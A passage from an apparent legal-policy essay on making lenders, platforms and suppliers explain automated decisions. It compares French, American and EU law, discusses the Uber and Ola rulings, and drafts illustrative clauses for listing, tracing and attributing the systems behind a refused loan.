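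## Drafting the duty and enforcing it

A statute that makes the lender the applicant's single contact still has to specify what the lender must send, when, and what happens if a supplier has deleted its records. Much of the wording already exists in French administrative law, American credit law and the EU's directive on platform work, each of which requires part of a system-level account. The French experience shows that courts can interpret such a duty so narrowly that it requires almost nothing.

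### France's rule on administrative algorithms

In France, Article L. 311-3-1 of the code governing the administration's dealings with the public requires an administration to tell a person when it bases an individual decision about her on algorithmic processing. If she asks how the processing worked, the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017 relatif aux droits des personnes* (2017), which Edwards and Veale describe, entitles her to know "le degré et le mode de contribution" (the degree and mode of contribution) of the processing to the decision. She is also entitled to know the data, their sources and weights, and the operations carried out. The administration may leave out secrets protected by law, and the law treats a request as refused if the administration does not answer within a month.

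The decree has applied since September 2017. If the fictional lender were a French public body, it would have to report that the score added 30 points and the flag subtracted 20, and that they came from the bureau and the vendor. However, the decree covers other organisations only as sources of data. It refers to "the algorithmic processing" in the singular and does not require anyone to check whether a source was right, so the lender's report would not reveal the stranger's debt.

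In practice the rule has achieved very little. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, examined 163 administrative court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that mention the article. All but two concern social benefits, mostly demands to repay money, and one lawyer represented the claimant in 90% of them. Only the Cergy-Pontoise court annulled a decision because the notice was missing.

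The courts usually reason that an algorithm only selected the claimant for a check, and that a sworn official then made the decision. Ducros and colleagues object that this splits a single process in two, since the demand for repayment would not have been made without the check, which would not have happened without the selection. The Dutch childcare cases had the same structure. In five rulings, courts even faulted the claimant for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved, which only the administration could know.

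Another weakness is that the sanction covers only fully automated decisions. Since 1 July 2020, these have been void if they lack the notice, as Etalab (2020), the French government's open data unit, explained to administrations. A Senate committee had proposed the same sanction for partly automated decisions, but the government moved it into a provision on full automation. In 37 of the rulings, the courts treated the notice as a formality that does not affect whether the decision is lawful.

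The distinction between selecting people for checks and making decisions about them may not last. Fifteen organisations are challenging the risk score that France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses to choose whom to check. An ethics group at Cnaf has noted a real risk that a court will treat a decisive score as an automated decision even if a person is involved. In a February 2026 filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026), one of the claimants, complained that Cnaf still insisted on keeping the disputed version's code secret, although it had just published a newer version made up of two models.

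A legislator who copies the French wording should therefore extend it to any system that selects people for a check, and set a consequence for leaving out the notice, no matter how much a human took part in the decision.

### American credit notices

American law divides the explanation of a credit refusal between two notices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the lender's reasons. Under Regulation B, these "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", so a lender cannot just reply that she failed to reach the required score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice if the refusal rests even partly on a credit bureau's report. In it, the lender names the bureau, gives the applicant's credit score if it used one, along with the main factors that lowered it, and states that the bureau did not make the decision. The applicant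 can then get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender that uses a points system to find its principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for the bureau score and 22 for income, with no flags. The loan applicant is 20 points below them because of the flag, 10 below on the bureau score and 3 above on income. The lender would name the flag first and her bureau score second, which is more useful to her than the counterfactual about earning 5,000 euros.

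The result depends on the comparison group, as it did for feature attribution. The commentary also allows the lender to compare her with all applicants. If they average 50 points for income, she is 25 points short and income becomes the first reason, though the other two should still appear on the list. The lender does not have to explain how or why any factor counted against her.

These notices cover several companies, but unevenly. If the fraud vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency, the Act's term for a bureau, the applicant gets the same details about the vendor. If it doesn't, she has to write to the lender within 60 days, and the lender need only disclose the nature of the information. Nobody has to combine the companies' corrections, so an applicant who disputes only the debt will still be refused at 50 points.

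The American rule for disputed items on credit reports deserves copying almost unchanged. A credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed item, and it must correct or delete the item if it is wrong or if the bureau cannot verify it. A bureau that has lost its evidence for a debt must therefore stop reporting it.

### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, is more explicit about multiple systems than the French and American rules. Under Article 9, a worker can request detailed information on "all relevant systems and their features", including the main parameters and their relative importance. The platform must give workers' representatives the same detail before it introduces a system.

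Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any individual decision "taken or supported by an automated decision-making system". They can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the authority to clarify them. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can then demand a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

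The phrase "taken or supported" avoids the argument that defeated most of the French claimants, because a system that selects a driver for checking arguably supports the decision that follows. But the reference to all relevant systems is in Article 9, which covers general information, while Article 11, which covers individual explanations, refers to a single system. Neither article requires a platform's data or software suppliers to help it comply.

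Suppose a courier platform uses an outside company's map, which wrongly shows a closed bridge as open. The fraud system compares the courier's route with the map and reports needless detours, and a manager suspends the account. The platform could list both systems under Article 9 of the directive and give "repeated detours" as its written reason under Article 11. The courier may guess that the map is wrong, but the directive doesn't require anyone to check.

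Its strongest feature is that it helps people who cannot investigate alone. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert when the platform consults them about a new system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs, if they are proportionate. Representatives and organisations with a legitimate interest can also go to court on behalf of one or more workers. Borrowers who are refused credit have no equivalent to the paid expert.

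Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, published just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. Most platform workers in the EU therefore still depend mainly on the GDPR when an app cuts off their access.

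### The cases against Uber and Ola

Drivers have already used the GDPR with some success. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, describes a highly rated Uber driver who lost his account after two years. The company accused him of "fraudulent activities" and told him nothing more. He and other drivers sued in Amsterdam. In March 2021 the district court ordered Uber to give him more information, though not under Article 22. It also ordered Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of one type of automated decision.

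The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further in April 2023. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the fraud cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. It also treated matching drivers with passengers and setting fares as automated decisions that Uber had to explain. Ola had to explain how it used each driver's fraud probability score and earnings profile when allocating rides. Neither company could refuse to give these explanations on the grounds of trade secrecy.

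The Ola ruling comes close to requiring system-level attribution, because one system's fraud score was an input to another system's decision and the explanation had to cover the connection. But Ola controlled both systems, so the court did not have to decide what a company must explain when the score comes from an outside vendor.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over similar conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the official summary, the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the fine was for making fully automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR, and for not telling them enough about it, contrary to Article 13. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision when the EDPB published the summary on 8 October.

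The automated decisions were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that no human intervened. Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A trace that names the reviewer and shows what that person saw would do much to settle such a dispute.

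The fine is large. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a maximum of 4%. But it punishes Uber for failing to involve humans and provide information, and does not require Uber to tell any driver which signal led to the deactivation or whether that signal was right. It also came six years after the drivers complained, and it may be overturned. European regulators had announced GDPR fines worth 7.1 billion euros by May 2026, but according to an analysis that PPC Land cites, nearly two fifths of that sum had been annulled by courts or was still being contested by companies.

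Article 22 is also an uncertain basis for a duty to explain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the United Kingdom has already replaced its version and, since February 2026, has permitted most significant automated decisions subject to safeguards. If the duty depends on whether a decision was "solely" automated, it could shrink whenever legislators revise that rule, which is another reason to define separately when the duty applies.

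### Product liability as a substitute

A legislator might ask whether attribution is needed at all, since courts can also decide cases by presuming what a claimant cannot prove. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, takes this approach. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this easier in stages:

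1. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
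4. If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant only has to show that what the court presumes is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a glucose sensor from one company sends readings to another company's dosing app, and a patient receives too much insulin. The patient can't tell which product failed. The directive lets the court consider how connected products can be expected to affect one another, and if both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. These rules may help a patient who needs compensation more than a long attribution report would.

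The directive would not help the applicant who was refused the loan, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. The stranger's debt did corrupt the applicant's credit file, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A companion proposal on AI liability would have extended similar presumptions to claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

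Even if the directive covered credit, overdetermination would remain a problem. If a court presumed that the bureau's error caused the refusal, the bureau could try to rebut this by showing that the flag alone was enough for a refusal, and the vendor could likewise point to the debt. National courts may have their own ways of dealing with two sufficient causes, but the presumption doesn't provide one. The presumption also leads to compensation, but the applicant first needs a corrected file.

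So presumptions complement a duty to attribute but cannot replace it. The pressure they put on the company that holds the evidence is worth borrowing, because a company that stands to lose if it cannot produce a record has a reason to keep it.

### Three illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, not proposals from any legislature. A real statute would also need definitions, transitional rules and rules for small claims. The clauses assume that the deployer is the single contact, that suppliers have a statutory duty to answer the deployer, and that everyone must keep the records described earlier.

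#### Illustration 1: a list of systems for everyone

> (1) A deployer that refuses, reduces or ends a person's credit, work or benefit must send her, with the decision, a list of the automated systems, outside data sources and human reviews involved. The list must include any system that selected her for a check.
>
> (2) For each entry, the deployer must name the organisation responsible, give the result it supplied about her and describe how the deployer used that result. The deployer must also name any step it skipped because of an earlier result.
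>
> (3) The deployer need not state which entry caused the decision.
>
> (4) If a system can give different results for the same data, the deployer must say so.
>
> (5) The deployer may withhold the rules of a fraud check, but not its result or the name of the organisation that ran it, unless another law forbids disclosure.
>
> (6) If the deployer cannot supply a complete list, the person may demand a new decision. The time limit for contesting the original decision starts only when she has the complete list.

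The adverse decision triggers the duty, so the applicant does not need to know she has any rights. This matters because nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to a survey by the country's data protection authority, as reported by PPC Land.

The loan applicant would receive a short letter stating that the bureau supplied a score of 30, the vendor raised a flag that subtracted 20 points, her income added 25 points, and no employee reviewed the result. She would know to check the data from both companies, though the letter would not show whether any of it was wrong.

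The clause does not define cause because the lender cannot yet know the cause. On the day of the refusal, the lender has no reason to doubt the score or the flag. If it had to name a cause, it would probably choose the applicant's income or the flag, and the applicant might stop looking after finding one error.

The rule on skipped steps is meant for the second lender, which refuses flagged applicants without requesting a score. Its refusal letter would also have to say that it had not yet consulted the bureau. The applicant could then check her credit file before applying again, instead of getting the flag removed and then being refused at 55 points.

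A lender could try to hide the two useful entries among dozens of minor ones, such as one for the software that checks postcodes. To prevent this, a regulator could prescribe for each sector a one-page form that starts with the results that changed the applicant's points.

#### Illustration 2: a trace when someone contests the decision

> (1) If the person contests the decision, the deployer must send her a trace of it within one month. Each organisation on the list must stop deleting the relevant records at once. Within two weeks it must check the data it used, asking its own suppliers where necessary, and send the deployer any corrected result.
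>
> (2) The deployer must rerun the decision with every combination of the corrections, using the versions in force on the day of the decision. An error or group of errors caused the decision if correcting all of it would have changed the outcome but correcting only part of it would not.
>
> (3) If an exact rerun is impossible, the deployer must give a range, or state the condition on which the outcome depends.
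>
> (4) The deployer may remove other people's data and fraud-detection rules from the person's copy, but must keep a complete copy for the regulator.
>
> (5) If an organisation has lost a record, the deployer must assume that it would have supported the person's account, provided that account is plausible and the organisation does not disprove it by other means.

The applicant only has to object to trigger the duty. She doesn't have to identify the mistake, because she usually can't. A one-month deadline is demanding for a chain of companies but not unrealistic. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

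For the refused loan, the bureau sends a corrected score of 45 and the vendor withdraws the flag. When the lender reruns the decision, the loan is approved only if both corrections are made. Under paragraph 2, the two errors together therefore caused the refusal, and neither company can excuse its own error by pointing to the other's.

Suppose the bureau has deleted both the old credit file and version 12 of its model. The applicant has a letter showing that another lender received a score of 45 for her the week before the bureau added the debt. Her account is plausible, so under paragraph 5 the lender must use a score of 45 unless the bureau disproves it. If she had no such evidence, the lender could still report under paragraph 3 that, without the flag, it would have approved the loan at any score of 35 or more.

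The assumption in paragraph 5 goes further than the American rule, and some people would abuse it. A borrower could wait until the records expire and then deny a genuine debt. The plausibility requirement helps, as does a deadline for objections that falls before the duty to keep records ends. The assumption should also apply only to the explanation of the past decision and any compensation for it. A lender that must assess whether someone can repay should not have to lend because a file is missing.

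With an agent, the deployer might report that refusals fell from 90 to 10 in 100 runs when it removed the insolvency note. Paragraph 2 refers to changing "the outcome", which is ambiguous when the outcome varies between runs. A legislator could count an error as a cause if correcting it makes the adverse result less likely by more than the margin of error. The person should still be told that removing the note would have made no difference in some runs.

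#### Illustration 3: a full causal attribution for a court or regulator

> (1) A court or regulator may order a full causal attribution if an organisation has not answered under the previous clause, if the decision did serious harm, or if a confirmed error may have affected other people.
>
> (2) An independent expert must report separately which steps produced the decision and which corrections would have reversed it.
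>
> (3) A group of steps produced the decision if correcting their results would have changed the outcome, and no smaller group would have been enough. The expert may keep the results of other steps as they actually were. If there is no correct result to compare with, the court or regulator must choose the comparison and give reasons.
>
> (4) The expert must give the margin of error of any repeated test, and may not base a finding solely on a language model's reading of the logs.
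>
> (5) An organisation may not refuse the expert access on grounds of secrecy. The court or regulator decides what the parties may see.
>
> (6) If an organisation has lost a record it had a duty to keep, the court may presume what the record would probably have shown, but not the causal link itself.
>
> (7) An attribution does not decide who was at fault.

At the first lender, the expert would find that the debt and the flag together produced the refusal and that correcting both would have reversed it. The separate reports in paragraph 2 matter at the second lender, where the flag alone produced the refusal but both corrections would still have been needed to reverse it. The vendor's lawyers would care most about what produced the refusal, and the applicant about what would have reversed it.

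Paragraph 3 adapts the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, so the regulator would still have to prescribe the variables.

Whether a court presumes a fact or presumes causation can decide a case. Suppose the bureau has lost its records, but the vendor can prove that its flag was justified because the account on the fraud list is the applicant's. A court that presumes only the facts would take the debt to be a stranger's and the correct score to be 45. The sum is then 45 + 25 − 20 = 50, so the lender would have refused the loan anyway and the bureau's error did not cause the refusal. A court that presumed causation could make the bureau pay for a refusal it did not cause.

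This is by far the most expensive of the three clauses, and the applicant in the example should never need it if the bureau and the vendor answer honestly. It is mainly useful when a company refuses to answer or a fault affects many files. Once the expert finds that the bureau's matching software ignores birth years, the regulator can order a search of the other files.

#### Making the clauses enforceable

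The French rule had no effective sanction for partly automated decisions, and the Uber fine took six years. A legislator could avoid both problems by letting the applicant collect a fixed sum for each day a trace is late, without proving any loss. The lender would pay her first and then recover the money from the supplier that caused the delay. Otherwise a small lender would pay for a large bureau's delay, and the bureau would have little reason to respond quickly.

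Fixed payments won't help someone who receives a trace on time if the trace is false. To address this, the legislator could borrow from the Platform Work Directive and let consumer organisations bring cases and appoint an expert. Large deployers and suppliers would pay proportionate costs. The expert could start by checking whether the companies' records of each exchange match.
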